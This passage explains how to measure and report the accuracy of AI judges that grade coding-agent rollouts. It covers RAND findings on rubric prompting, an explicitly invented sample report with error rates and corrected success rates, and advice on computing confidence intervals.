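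Better instructions might prevent some of the judge's errors. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a judge on essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to elicit harmful answers. Giving the judge one complete rubric worked best, cutting the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separately scored criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. Having a model rewrite the rubric or automatically optimising the prompt also did poorly, often because the new prompts fitted the artificial examples used to develop them too closely.

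The RAND result is compatible with Yang, Hu and colleagues' finding that judging five criteria separately reduced self-preference, because a prompt can make a judge fairer to other models but less accurate overall. Dev and colleagues didn't test code, so a developer should compare a single rubric with a split one on labelled rollouts before choosing.

### A report for one judge–policy pair

Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is corrected and how, the number of labels, the judge's error rates with intervals, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. A coding evaluation also needs to describe what the judge read and how the two models are related. Here is an invented example for a small coder, Coder S, and a closed judge, Judge L:

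| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Policy | Coder S 14B, weights dated 3 November 2026; temperature 0.7; named scaffold version; limit of 100 steps |
| Tasks | 1,300 bug fixes, one rollout each |
| Judge | Judge L, version dated 15 October 2026; temperature 0; one pass per rollout |
| Prompt and rubric | Full text attached; one rubric, scores from 0 to 10, no request for a repaired program; pass mark of 6, fixed in advance |
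| What the judge saw | Bug report, all commands and outputs, final code; no hidden test results, reference solution or model names |
| Trusted labels | Random sample of 300 rollouts; strengthened tests plus one expert who didn't see the judge's scores; 126 correct |
| Judged rate | 56% of the 1,000 unlabelled rollouts (53% to 59%) |
| TPR on Coder S | 119 of 126, or 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) |
| TNR on Coder S | 121 of 174, or 0.70 (0.62 to 0.76) |
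| Corrected success rate | 41% (37% to 46%), using PPI++ |
| Second judge | Judge M, from another developer: judged rate 36%, TPR 0.80 (0.72 to 0.86), TNR 0.95 (0.90 to 0.97), corrected rate 42% (37% to 46%) |
| Known shared ancestry | Coder S's developers trained it partly on output from an older model in Judge L's family; no known link to Judge M |
| Use in training | The developers say they used neither judge's scores as a reward |

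The report should also include the distribution of scores, here for the 1,000 unlabelled rollouts:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 12 | 28 | 65 | 110 | 130 | 95 | 70 | 150 | 210 | 105 | 25 |

This shows that the scores haven't collapsed and that raising the pass mark to 7 would lower the judged rate to 49%.

Judge L's TNR is low because it accepted 53 of the 174 failed rollouts in the sample. To tell whether its link to Coder S explains some of these wrong acceptances, the developer would need the comparison described earlier, which uses an unrelated coder's failed rollouts.

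The judges' raw rates differ by 20 points and their corrected rates by only 1. This agreement doesn't guarantee that the corrected rates are accurate, because both corrections use the same 300 labels. If the expert and the tests both missed a common fault, both corrected rates would be too high.

The intervals cover the random choice of rollouts and labels, but not mistakes in the labels or changes to the prompt. They also assume that rollouts are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With several rollouts per task, the developer should therefore calculate the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resampled whole papers when it used a model to find matching comments in reviews of scientific papers. It reported the model's error rates as counts (61 of 70 and 91 of 94) and stated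 its assumption that those rates held for all 65,704 pairs of comments.

To claim that Coder S beats another coder, the developer would also need labels for the other coder's rollouts, preferably on the same tasks. The report should give the difference between the two corrected rates with its own interval, along with the difference in *J*.
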